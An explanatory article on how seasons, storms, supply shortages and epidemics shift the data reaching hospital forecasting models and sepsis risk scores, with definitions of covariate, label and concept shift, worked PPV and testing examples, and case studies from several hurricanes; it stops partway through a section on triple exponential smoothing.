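# Distribution shift in deployed clinical models during seasons and emergencies

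## Clinical models in hospitals and the ways their data can shift

Hospitals use statistical and machine-learning models mainly to forecast how many patients will arrive or need a bed, and to estimate the risk that a particular patient will develop a complication, need admission or die. Developers build both kinds of model from past records, on the assumption that future patients will resemble past ones. Distribution shift, also called dataset shift, data shift or drift, is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Every winter causes some shift, and storms and epidemics can cause a great deal at once. For example, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of inpatients setting off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% across those hospitals in the spring of 2020.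 The COVID-19 pandemic is by far the best-measured emergency of this kind, and there is less research on ordinary seasons and local disasters.

### Forecasts of patient numbers and risk scores for single patients

A forecasting model needs very little information. Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, compared five methods on 3,202 days of visit counts from one American emergency department with about 31,000 visits a year. The inputs were the weekday, the month, public holidays, the counts from 1 to 30 days earlier and various running averages, with no data about individual patients. The methods predicted the number of visits for each of the next seven days. Medical directors and administrators use such forecasts to decide each week how many doctors, nurses and beds to provide. The three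 best methods were off by nine to ten patients a day on average. One of them was seasonal ARIMA, a long-established statistical technique that doesn't use machine learning.

Some forecasters add weather data to their models. In *Weather information improves a predictive model of emergency department arrivals*, this raised the share of the variation in arrivals that the model explained from about 42% to 48%, though the model still under-predicted the most extreme days. Neither model has an input for epidemics, so an epidemic affects the forecast only through the recent counts, after patients have started to arrive or to stay away.

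Risk scores draw on much more data. A widely used one, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records. It warns hospitals of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and for which early treatment saves lives. Version 2 of the model dates from 2022 and uses 66 features of the patient's record, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the kinds of features: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs given, procedures and earlier use of care. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Each health system picks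 its own threshold, and a score above it alerts a clinician, who decides whether to start treatment. Scores for deterioration, admission and death work in much the same way and differ mainly in who receives them.

Several of those inputs reflect what staff do as much as the patient's condition. A nursing assessment is recorded only when a nurse makes one, and an order for antibiotics reflects a doctor's suspicion of infection. Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give this as one possible reason the model performed poorly in outside tests. A risk score can therefore become less accurate when staff change how they work, even if the patients stay the same.

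### Locked models and models that hospitals update

A locked model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn inputs into a prediction, stay fixed after deployment. Version 1 of the Epic model has fixed coefficients. Version 2 allows a hospital to tune the parameters on its own past records, and all four health systems in the 2026 validation did this before switching the model on. This tuning fits the model to the hospital's past data but does not keep it current afterwards. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

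Deployed models can be updated in several ways. Recalibration, the lightest, adjusts the predicted risks to match observed rates without relearning the whole model. Retraining on a fresh block of records goes further. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of an expert group at the UK medicines and devices regulator, describes learning from blocks of data as common for deployed clinical models. Continual learning repeatedly updates a deployed model as new data arrive.

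Forecasting models are easier to refresh because the true count is known by midnight. Huang and colleagues refitted their model for each weekly forecast, using data from the preceding 365 days. This keeps the model current, but a one-year window contains only one winter. If that winter was abnormal, the training data include no other winter to offset it.

A locked model's output can still change. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography machines, although the model itself had not changed.

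### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for everything a model takes in about a patient and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and distribution shift means that P(X,Y) differs between the building data and the data in use. Two ways of splitting it produce the usual types:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome. The definitions below follow *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025). Subscript 0 marks the data used to build the model, and subscript 1 marks the data the model receives in use.

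In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same:

P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), while P₀(Y|X) = P₁(Y|X)

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients that a hospital then uses on younger ones. A given set of test results still implies the same risk, but the hospital sees different sets of results, some of them rare in the training data.

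In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common while patients with a given outcome look the same as before:

P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y), while P₀(X|Y) = P₁(X|Y)

An outbreak is the standard example of label shift. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio P(X|sick) / P(X|well), and label shift doesn't change that ratio. Suppose a model moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do, the rates in an example from Guan and colleagues. The overall odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and every patient's odds rise by the same factor. Someone whose predicted risk is 30% now has a true risk of about 49%. The ranking of patients by risk doesn't change, so applying the same correction to every patient's odds repairs the model.

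In concept shift, the same inputs now imply a different risk:

P₀(Y|X) ≠ P₁(Y|X)

Rotalinti and colleagues give COVID-19 vaccination as an example of concept shift. Vaccination changed the relation between infection and death, so a model without vaccination status as an input would overstate the risk of death for vaccinated patients. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the sepsis arithmetic shows, but it does so uniformly. Concept shift can raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others, in which case no single correction works for all of them.

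Researchers don't always use these terms as strictly as the formulas define them. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015), one of the origins of the formal treatment, counts any change in P(X) as covariate drift and reserves the word "pure" for cases where P(Y|X) stays the same. Rotalinti and colleagues also use the broad sense, so their table lists the mammography update as covariate drift. It hardly fits the strict definition, because the same pixel values meant something different after the update. The distinction affects which fix will work. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and reweight the data, a standard remedy for covariate shift, but performance barely improves. The right fix is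 to calibrate the measurements, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient.

Butler and colleagues add that mixed shifts are more common in health care than pure ones. Changes in record-keeping are one source. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in when and what staff record about a patient, and treats it as both covariate and concept shift. For example, a hospital that used to order a certain blood test only when a doctor suspected a problem might start ordering it for every fever. More patients would then have a result on file, and having one would no longer mean that a doctor was worried.

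### How a shift runs over time

The types above don't describe how a shift unfolds over time. A common list, which goes back at least to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) keeps the same four. In a hospital, a storm and a new laboratory test both count as sudden under this list, although the storm is over in days and the new test is permanent. Webb and colleagues have a separate category, the "blip", for a short interruption after which the old pattern returns.

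Four patterns of shift matter for hospitals. Seasonal shifts recur. A storm causes a sudden, temporary shift, while a new laboratory test or a new official definition of sepsis causes a sudden, lasting one. An ageing population causes a gradual shift. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual change typically takes five to ten years and abrupt change takes days or weeks.

In *dashi*, a paper on software for charting shifts, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) analysed the free-text notes of 2.57 million emergency calls in the Valencia region from 2014 to 2025, which show most of these shifts together. The wording of the notes alone clearly separated warm months from cold ones. A change of protocol and storage system at the end of 2014 left a permanent break in the data, and models trained only on the earliest data did worst across the following years. The data also drifted slowly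 over the period. A sudden shift can make a model's task easier. In 2020 the models' accuracy rose for a time, whichever years they had trained on. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to lockdown, which removed many injuries and routine emergencies and left a more uniform set of calls.

Seasons and storms are both temporary, but past data is more useful for preparing for seasons. Winter comes at roughly the same time each year, although Webb and colleagues point out that its start and length vary. A developer can prepare for the next one by training on several full years of records, adding the calendar as an input, or keeping separate corrections for separate seasons. A particular storm has few precedents in a hospital's data, and sometimes none. It may also end before staff have recorded enough outcomes to learn from, and a model refitted to storm conditions would then be used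 on ordinary patients. Webb and colleagues warn more generally that a system that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy unless it detects the end and restores the old model.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues divide their advice the same way. For seasons, they recommend season-aware recalibration and alarm thresholds, or sub-models for each season. For abrupt shifts, they recommend urgent review, restricting or freezing automated use until it is safe again, and retraining if new data allow. They did not test these recommendations. No classification solves the practical problem that a temporary shift can look exactly like a lasting one in its first week. The pandemic, for example, began as suddenly as a storm but lasted for years.

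### Measures of performance

Forecasts of patient numbers are usually judged by the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. Each day's error is the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual count, divided by the actual count, and MAPE is the average of these errors over all days. The best models of Huang and colleagues had a MAPE of 13.8%, and their weakest had 17.3%. A miss of ten patients counts as a 10% error on a day with 100 visits but 20% on a day with 50, so when visits collapse, MAPE rises even if the misses are no larger.

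Evaluating a risk score requires several measures, because a score can do well on one and poorly on another. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which ranking stayed stable over nine years while calibration worsened.

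Once a hospital sets a threshold, further measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone. The alert rate is the share of all patients flagged. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the outcome, and it is what a nurse answering alerts experiences directly. These quantities are tied together. The patients who are both flagged and ill make up a fraction of all patients equal to sensitivity × outcome rate. Dividing that by the fraction flagged gives

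PPV = sensitivity × outcome rate / share of patients flagged

The identity holds for any model and any kind of shift, provided all four numbers are calculated from the same patients. If the alert rate doubles while sensitivity and the outcome rate stay the same, PPV halves.

PPV can also fall even if the model ranks patients as well as before. A hypothetical sepsis model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of about 47% when 10% of patients have sepsis. If label shift cuts that rate to 2%, the PPV falls to about 14%.

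| | Sepsis rate 10% | Sepsis rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

The identity gives the same results, 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.170 = 47% and 0.8 × 0.02 / 0.114 = 14%. AUROC is equal in both columns because the scores within each group have not changed. It is based on comparisons between one ill patient and one well patient, so it does not depend on the size of the groups.

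Real hospitals show a similar pattern. In the 2026 validation of the Epic model, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the model had an AUROC of 0.92 and a PPV of 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. At Oregon Health & Science University, it had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher PPV, 26%. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients in the analysis.

Figures from different studies are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. When they counted each stay once, using its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%.

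Their breakdown by age also provides real numbers for an example of covariate shift. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that the model flagged about 1% of stays by patients under 34 and about 35% of stays by patients over 69, for an overall alert rate of 14%. If half of the patients outside the oldest group stayed away, as they might during an epidemic, and nothing else changed, the alert rate would rise to about 18%. PPV would hardly change, because sepsis would be more common among the remaining patients. A rising alert rate shows that the patients or the records have changed, but the hospital still needs the outcomes to know whether the alerts have become less accurate.

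## How seasons and emergencies change a hospital's patients and records

A storm or an epidemic reaches a clinical model only through the hospital's records. Before an illness becomes data, the patient has to come in, staff have to measure something, and the result has to get into the computer. For any one condition, roughly,

recorded cases = people with the condition × share who come × share of those whom staff test × share of results that reach the record

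An event can change one of these factors without changing the others. A flu wave raises the number of people who are ill, a flooded road lowers the share of ill people who come to the hospital, and a shortage of test bottles lowers the share of patients whom staff test. The final count doesn't show which factor changed, and two changes can cancel each other out.

### Seasonal, weekly and daily cycles

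Patient numbers vary widely even in ordinary times. *The Impact of a Case of Ebola Virus Disease* reports that total daily emergency visits across 44 hospitals around Dallas and Fort Worth ranged from 4,826 to 12,848 between July 2013 and September 2014, with a mean of 8,875 and a peak in January. Visits for fever varied proportionally more, from 214 to 1,150 a day, and peaked in December and January, so winter changes the mix of patients as well as their number. Asthma visits peaked in February and September. These figures predate COVID-19, which added another virus to the respiratory season, so they are a poor guide to the size of a winter peak today.

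Visits to the same hospitals rose after a small emergency, the confirmation of a single Ebola case on 30 September 2014. They averaged about 9,440 a day, 6% more than before, and stayed above the earlier level until June 2015. Fear of Ebola may have brought people in, but a worse flu season would have produced a similar rise, and the data from before the case include only one winter for comparison.

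In summer, hot spells bring heat exhaustion and dehydration, and dry spells bring wildfire smoke. *US Emergency Department Use and Operations Amid Natural Disasters* (Patel, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of smoke and storms. When smoke from Canadian fires reached New York City in June 2023, emergency visits for asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease rose by 44% over three days. In California, visits for accidental injuries fell by an estimated 19% on days of heavy smoke, probably because people with lesser complaints stayed at home. Breathing problems there appeared almost at once and heart problems followed several days later, so one smoke event can shift the mix of patients twice within a week.

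The amount of testing varies with the day of the week. *Blood culture bottle shortage mitigation efforts* (Doern, Whitman and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at a health system in Virginia took about 155 blood cultures a day from Monday to Wednesday and 134 a day from Thursday to Sunday. A blood culture is a test that grows any bacteria present in a blood sample. The difference may partly reflect the number of patients in the hospital and partly doctors' habits.

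The daily cycle of emergency arrivals is stable. In Townsville, Australia, emergency patients arrive mostly between 9 a.m. and noon and between 6 and 9 p.m. *Emergency Department Presentations following Tropical Cyclone Yasi* shows that this pattern mostly held through the cyclone of February 2011, except on the night of the storm, when the roads were closed to ambulances and only one patient arrived between 8.20 p.m. and 7 a.m.

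### Visits before, during and after a storm

Hurricane Isabel reached the Virginia coast on 18 September 2003. In *Regional impact of Hurricane Isabel on emergency departments in coastal southeastern Virginia*, Smith and Graffeo (2005) compared visits to six hospitals in one health system from the day of landfall with the average of the previous six months. Visits fell by 46% on the day of landfall, then were 25% above average for four days. They peaked at 905 the day after landfall.

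| | Previous six months, daily average | Day of landfall | Next four days, daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 670 | 359 | 840 |
| Medical complaints | 483 (72%) | 263 (73%) | 564 (67%) |
| Minor trauma | 169 (25%) | 88 (25%) | 263 (31%) |
| Major trauma | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Psychiatric complaints | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of patients admitted | 13% | 19% | 12% (first day only) |

On the day of landfall, medical complaints and minor injuries fell by nearly the same proportion, so the mix of complaints hardly changed. But the share of patients admitted rose from 13% to 19%, because visits dropped by nearly half while admissions dropped by roughly a fifth, from about 87 a day to about 68. The patients who came that day were, on average, sicker than those who normally come with the same kind of complaint.

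The type of shift depends on the model's inputs as well as on the event. Isabel caused concept shift for a model that predicts admission from the complaint category alone, because the same complaint carried a higher chance of admission. For a model that also uses vital signs and laboratory values, the same day might look like covariate shift, because those inputs would show that the patients were sicker.

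Other storms produced a similar fall and rise in visits. In *The Impact of a series of hurricanes*, Platz, Silvestri and colleagues studied two emergency departments in central Florida through three hurricanes in 2004. Visits fell on the day of each storm and rose sharply once the weather improved, but they fell further during the second and third hurricanes than during the first. A hospital that used its data from the first hurricane to predict visits during the second would have underestimated the drop. In Townsville, visits peaked at 372 on 4 February, about 36 hours after Cyclone Yasi passed, and averaged 222 a day over the study period, compared with 162 a year earlier.

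Some hospitals also see a rise before the storm. *Impact of Hurricane Harvey on Healthcare Utilization and Emergency Department Operations* cites earlier studies that found two peaks, the first in hospitals taking in patients from facilities being evacuated. An inland hospital and a coastal one can therefore have opposite shifts on the same day.

By contrast, the largest study of hurricanes, *Effects of Hurricanes on Emergency Department Utilization* (Heslin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020), found that the overall weekly rate of visits barely changed among residents of 344 counties after seven hurricanes between 2005 and 2016. This is partly because weekly rates combine busy days with quieter ones. For Isabel, the average over landfall day and the four busy days after it was 744 visits, only 11% above normal, and including two ordinary days to make a full week would bring it closer still. Many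 of the 344 counties were also some distance from the hurricane's path. The mix of diseases and ages did change, most of all near the path. Respiratory disorders rose more than any other category, mainly two to three weeks after the storm, when hospital staff might think the emergency was over.

### Who makes up the surge

Age makes a large difference. In *Impact of Hurricanes on Injury-Related Emergency Department Visits, 2005-2016*, Weiss, Barrett and Freeman (2020) looked only at injuries for the same seven hurricanes. They compared each week with the average of the four weeks before landfall and reported changes of 10% or more.

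In the week of the hurricane, people aged 65 and over in counties directly in its path made 48% more visits for injuries treated without admission, and their injury admissions rose by 53%. For adults under 65, visits without admission did not change notably. In counties near the path but outside it, children's visits without admission fell by 19%, while those of the over-65s rose by 28%. A model that includes age can account for some of this, but it has no information about whether an older patient broke a hip falling in a dark stairwell or has no power at home to return to.

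Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in October 2012, kept some patients away from emergency departments and brought in others who couldn't stay at home. According to *Perspectives on the Health Effects of Hurricanes*, overall emergency department use fell in the most vulnerable evacuation zone immediately after the storm, but patients who depended on dialysis or ventilators became more likely to come. Dialysis machines need electricity and clean water, and a patient who misses sessions can be in danger within days. Patel and colleagues report that in lower Manhattan, visits by people aged 80 and over rose by 114%, more patients needed dialysis or had breathing equipment that had failed, and some came for food and water.

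People with diabetes were another such group. *Acute post-disaster medical needs of patients with diabetes* reports that in the city's evacuation zone 1, weekly visits with diabetes as the main diagnosis rose from 31 to 60, and visits with diabetes as a secondary diagnosis rose from 259 to 420. Among patients with diabetes as a secondary diagnosis, the share aged 65 and over rose from 50% to 60%.

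The extra patients after a storm may be less ill than usual, even though those who come during it are sicker. *Impact of Superstorm Sandy on Medicare Patients’ Utilization of Hospitals* found that emergency visits by New Jersey patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65, rose by 14.3% in the week after Sandy. Only 20% of the additional visits ended in admission, compared with 40% of visits in normal times, which implies that the overall admission share fell to about 37.5%. Visits rose by 35.5% in the hardest-hit counties but fell in the least affected ones, so a model used across the state would have faced opposite shifts at different hospitals.

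### Effects far from the storm

Hurricane Harvey struck the Texas coast on 25 August 2017, and many people fled inland, some to Dallas–Fort Worth, about 260 miles away. In *A Spatial and Temporal Investigation of Medical Surge in Dallas–Fort Worth*, Stephens, Wilt and colleagues (2020) estimated that visits to 55 hospitals there immediately rose by about 11%, adding some 16,500 visits before numbers returned to normal on 21 September. They attribute the surge to the hurricane and the evacuation.

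Identifiable evacuees account for only about 4% of the increase in visits. Visits by residents of the 60 disaster counties more than doubled, but this added only 654 visits. Some evacuees probably gave the address of a shelter or a relative and were recorded as locals, but they are very unlikely to account for the other 15,800 extra visits.

The school calendar may account for much of the rest. Harvey arrived around the start of the school year, and asthma in the same region had peaked in September three years earlier. The analysis ran from March 2017 to January 2018, so it had no earlier autumn for comparison. In Houston, *Pediatric Emergency Departments and Urgent Care Visits in Houston after Hurricane Harvey* found that the odds of a child coming in with asthma rose nearly fourfold in the 30 days after the storm. But asthma and respiratory infections had also risen in early autumn 2016,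 without a hurricane. The 11% in Dallas–Fort Worth probably reflects both the storm and the season, in unknown proportions.

Comparing affected places with unaffected ones over the same weeks can separate a disaster's effects from the season's. In *Nature Medicine*, Salas, Burke and colleagues (2024) studied 42 American weather disasters between 2011 and 2016 that each caused at least a billion dollars of damage. They compared changes among Medicare patients in affected counties with changes in similar, unaffected counties. According to Scientific American, emergency visits and deaths were still more than 1% above their earlier level one week after the disasters, and deaths stayed high for up to six weeks.

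An average of 1% would not cause problems for most models, but counties differ widely. Mass General Brigham, the lead researcher's institution, says mortality rates in the counties with the greatest economic losses were two to four times those of affected counties as a whole. This presumably refers to the increase in deaths rather than the death rate itself.

### Need that never reaches the hospital

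Hurricane Helene, which devastated western North Carolina in September 2024, shows how a disaster can increase the need for care while reducing access to it. *Emergency Department Burden of Mental Health and Substance Misuse After Hurricane Helene* (Sugg, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency visits in 19 counties after the storm with visits on the same dates in 2023. Alcohol-related visits were 35% higher in the first two weeks, 47% higher in weeks three to seven, and 36% higher in weeks eight to fourteen. Anxiety visits rose by 12% to 17%. Visits for depression, suicidal behaviour and mental health overall did not change significantly.

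Sugg and colleagues doubt that this means people were well. Broken roads and bridges had cut off whole communities, and someone with depression may not attempt the journey. Differences between counties support their view. In the first two weeks, alcohol-related visits rose by 59% in counties where fewer people were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but by only 15% in counties where more were. A model trained on these records could underestimate need in poor counties with few visits. The comparison uses only one earlier autumn, so it can't show how much visits vary from year to year.

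After Hurricane Helene, some patients who would normally see a family doctor went to emergency departments instead. Direct Relief's *Lights Out* (2025), a survey of clinics for poorer patients in four southeastern states, reports that power cuts from Helene and then Hurricane Milton closed sites at 54% of the providers who took part. The providers cancelled nearly 28,000 appointments. According to the health reporter Atwater's account of work by Jen Runkle's group at NC State University, emergency visits in western North Carolina for conditions that primary care usually handles rose by 7% among adults and 12% among young people in the three months after Helene, about 3,000 extra visits.

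For small groups of patients, the change could be much larger. *Maternal Health in the First Months After Hurricane Helene* (2026) counts 266 emergency visits for anxiety during pregnancy, 99 more than expected (59%). Visits for haemorrhage after childbirth rose by 46%, to 148. Counts this small can vary noticeably by chance, and a single hospital would see only a handful of the cases.

### Shifts that start in the care system

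A hospital's patients also change when other parts of the health system stop working or when the hospital cancels work. Planned surgery is usually the easiest to cancel. Rethinking65's *Hurricanes Linked to Rise in Hospitalizations for Older Adults* (2021) describes a study in which non-emergency hospital admissions for certain cancers fell after hurricanes, which suggests that patients or hospitals had canceled scheduled procedures. Patients with planned admissions tend to be well enough to wait, so without them a ward's average risk is higher even if no individual patient is sicker. The same thing happened on a far larger scale in spring 2020, when the number of hospital inpatients fell.

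When a hospital closes, its patients go to other hospitals. Tropical Storm Allison flooded Houston in 2001 and forced nine hospitals to close or cut services, which removed close to 1,700 beds, according to Patel and colleagues. Waits in the emergency departments that stayed open reached 18 to 21 hours. Waits that long change the data, because the first blood test may come many hours after arrival instead of within the first hour or two, and patients who give up and leave have no results. The receiving department also often can't open the new patients' old records, so a model may treat someone with long-standing kidney disease as having no known illness.

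This kind of displacement can last. Psychiatric emergency visits at Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn were nearly 32% higher in the year after Sandy than in the year before. Patel and colleagues think similar increases at other New York hospitals came from patients whose usual hospitals were out of service.

When a hospital closes and its patients go elsewhere, its records can make them look less ill. *Access to Care for VA Dialysis Patients During Superstorm Sandy* followed about 47 dialysis patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Manhattan. In the year after the storm, their outpatient visits fell from 8,136 to 6,994 and their dialysis visits from 6,183 to 4,977. Over the same period, their visits to facilities outside the VA rose from 383 to 1,895. A model that treats earlier visits as a sign of poor health would rate these patients as healthier if it used only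 the VA's records.

Telephone and video visits keep patients in contact with their doctors but leave thinner records, because they include no blood tests, and no blood pressure readings unless the patient has a monitor at home. The VA's home-care programme in Houston normally made about 100 visits a day, including calls. *Preparedness and response activities of the US Department of Veterans Affairs* reports that the number rose to 225 on the day Hurricane Harvey made landfall, fell to 50 four days later, and passed 300 the day after that. Billing data can miss such care entirely. *Hurricane Helene*, an account from a clinic inside the storm area, describes thousands of hours of care by video, phone and online messages that fitted none of the insurers' payment categories.

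### Shortages and missing values

A supply shortage can change a hospital's records even if no disaster has hit the hospital. In June 2024 the manufacturer Becton Dickinson ran short of the bottles used to grow blood cultures. The Virginia health system that Doern and colleagues studied sent out warnings, redistributed its stock, and changed the electronic order to make doctors state whether the patient was at high or low risk of a bloodstream infection. Cultures fell from 140 a day to 90, a drop of 36%. In the main emergency department they fell by 42%, and the share that came back positive nearly doubled, from 10.2% to 19.5%.

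Bloodstream infections need not have become more common for this to happen. By Bayes' rule,

P(infected | tested) = P(tested | infected) × P(infected) / P(tested)

Suppose doctors still tested every infected patient they would have tested before, and infection was as common as before. Then only P(tested) changes on the right-hand side, falling to 0.58 of its earlier value. Positivity rises by a factor of 1/0.58, or 1.72, from 10.2% to about 17.6%. This calculation is rough because it treats each culture as one patient and the two measured changes have different baseline periods. But the result is close to the observed 19.5%, so most of the increase could have come from doctors skipping tests that would have been negative.

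Doern and colleagues also counted infected patients and found no sign of a large drop. The health system diagnosed 94 people with bacteria in the blood in the first three weeks of July 2024, equivalent to about 139 for the full month, compared with 114 and 159 in the two previous Julys. The researchers were concerned about the quality of the negative results. Doctors normally order two sets of bottles, but the share of patients with only one set rose from 17% in earlier summers to 36% during the shortage. Among infected patients in the summers of 2022 to 2024, a third had been positive in only one of two sets, so the researchers estimate that single sets would miss about 17% of infections. A negative culture therefore became weaker evidence that a patient was free of infection.

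The meaning of a missing result changed too. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 24 have a bloodstream infection. Doctors normally test the 200 patients they are most worried about, but a shortage forces them to drop the 80 who worry them least from that group and test only the other 120.

| | Normal supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 200 | 120 |
| Infected among the tested | 20 (10%) | 18 (15%) |
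| Not tested | 800 | 880 |
| Infected among the untested | 4 (0.5%) | 6 (0.7%) |

The risk rises in both groups, though the same 24 people are infected throughout, because the 80 patients who moved were less likely to be infected than the rest of the tested group and more likely than the untested. Many models use the presence of a test as an input, or fill in a missing value with a typical one, and both methods depend on the old testing habits. The same shift happens in reverse in the earlier example of a hospital that starts testing every fever.

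Blood cultures can affect the recorded outcome as well as the model's inputs. The official American measure of sepsis care includes them, according to *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship*. If a hospital identifies sepsis cases partly by whether someone ordered a culture, fewer cultures mean fewer recorded cases, which changes the model's apparent accuracy. The disruption can also last much longer than a storm. At the University of Pennsylvania, Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage*, describe a limit of one set per patient every 24 hours that ran from 26 June to 23 December 2024.

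Hurricane Helene caused a shortage of intravenous fluids when it damaged one of the largest American factories that make them. *Reduced Intravenous Fluid Use and Operational Effects Among Emergency Department Patients* (2026) compared care at nine hospitals during the shortage with care the previous autumn and winter. Among emergency department patients who were sent home, the share given intravenous fluids fell from 19.0% to 6.4%. Patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, received them about as often as before. Intravenous fluids had been a routine treatment for headache or abdominal pain, but during the shortage, receiving them became a much stronger sign of serious illness. Patients with several common conditions also stayed in the department longer, by about half an hour for those with diverticulitis, a bowel inflammation.

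Children's hospitals also saved fluids. UVA Department of Emergency Medicine's *Dr. Kathleen Noorbakhsh Contributes to National Study on Pediatric IV Fluid Use* (2025) describes a study of more than 1.1 million visits to 42 hospitals. Lurie Children's *Researchers Evaluate Intravenous Fluid Use in Emergency Departments Following Hurricane Helene* reports less blood testing and fewer admissions, with no change in the number of children who came back and needed admission. Nurses often draw blood when they place a drip, which may be why blood testing fell along with fluid use. The records a model receives are therefore missing laboratory values unrelated to the shortage, as well as the treatment itself.

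### Outages and what reaches the record

Cyberattacks and computer outages reduce the last factor, the share of results that reach the record. Staff keep treating patients but write on paper. Monitors stop sending vital signs, and the laboratory may have to phone in its results. If clerks type in the notes later, the computer may record the time of typing instead of the time of measurement. A model that looks for a rising heart rate over six hours will then find six readings in the same minute. An attacked hospital may also turn ambulances away, which sends neighbouring hospitals the same kind of unfamiliar patients that a flood does. Visit counts can't show how large the gaps in the record are, because the counts come from the same computers.

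A storm can cause a similar gap in the data. After Hurricane Helene, Mark McNeill, a family doctor in Asheville, had to leave for Winston-Salem to get back online. He told Atwater that he found an inbox full of messages about patients who still needed their medicines. *Hurricane Florence–Related Emergency Department Visits* (Tanz, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes North Carolina's public health system, which collects complaints, triage notes, vital signs and diagnosis codes every day from all 124 civilian emergency departments in the state. In such a system, a day without visits from one hospital might mean that nobody came or that the hospital couldn't send its data.

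Staff may record different things in an emergency even when the computers are working. In the week after Sandy, New York emergency departments entered "inadequate housing" as a secondary diagnosis 83 times, compared with the usual two, while "lack of housing" rose only from about 261 to 289. Patel and colleagues attributed the increase to both old and new housing problems. The storm damaged homes, but clinicians also had to choose between two similar codes, and they had an obvious reason to ask about housing, which they would normally skip. Some of the fortyfold rise may therefore come from patients whose housing was just as bad before the storm.

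## Forecasting emergency department visits through a disaster or epidemic

When a disaster or epidemic changes the number of emergency department visits, the forecast is wrong. The unusual count then becomes part of the data used for later forecasts, so the event can cause errors long after it has ended.

NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a staffing and bed-planning tool that predicts admissions through accident and emergency (A&E) departments three weeks ahead. It breaks the forecast down by age group so that managers know, for example, how many children's beds they will need. According to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (2025), 50 NHS organisations were using the tool by December 2025, with about 170 active users a month. The announcement, made during a winter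 of record flu cases, gives no accuracy figures. Errors in such a forecast can mean that the hospital pays staff who have too little to do, if it is too high, or that patients wait, if it is too low.

### How triple exponential smoothing works

Triple exponential smoothing, also known as the Holt–Winters method, is a standard way to forecast a seasonal series. It keeps three running estimates. The level L is the current typical number of visits, the trend T is the change in that number per period, and the seasonal terms S record how far each weekday or month usually lies above or below the level. After each new count y, the method updates all three:

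Level: Lₜ = α(yₜ − Sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(Lₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₁)

Trend: Tₜ = β(Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)Tₜ₋₁

Season: Sₜ = γ(yₜ − Lₜ) + (1 − γ)Sₜ₋ₘ

Here m is the number of periods in one season, which is 7 for a weekly pattern in daily data and 12 for a yearly pattern in monthly data. The forecast for h periods ahead, up to one full season, is

Fₜ₊ₕ = Lₜ + hTₜ + Sₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ

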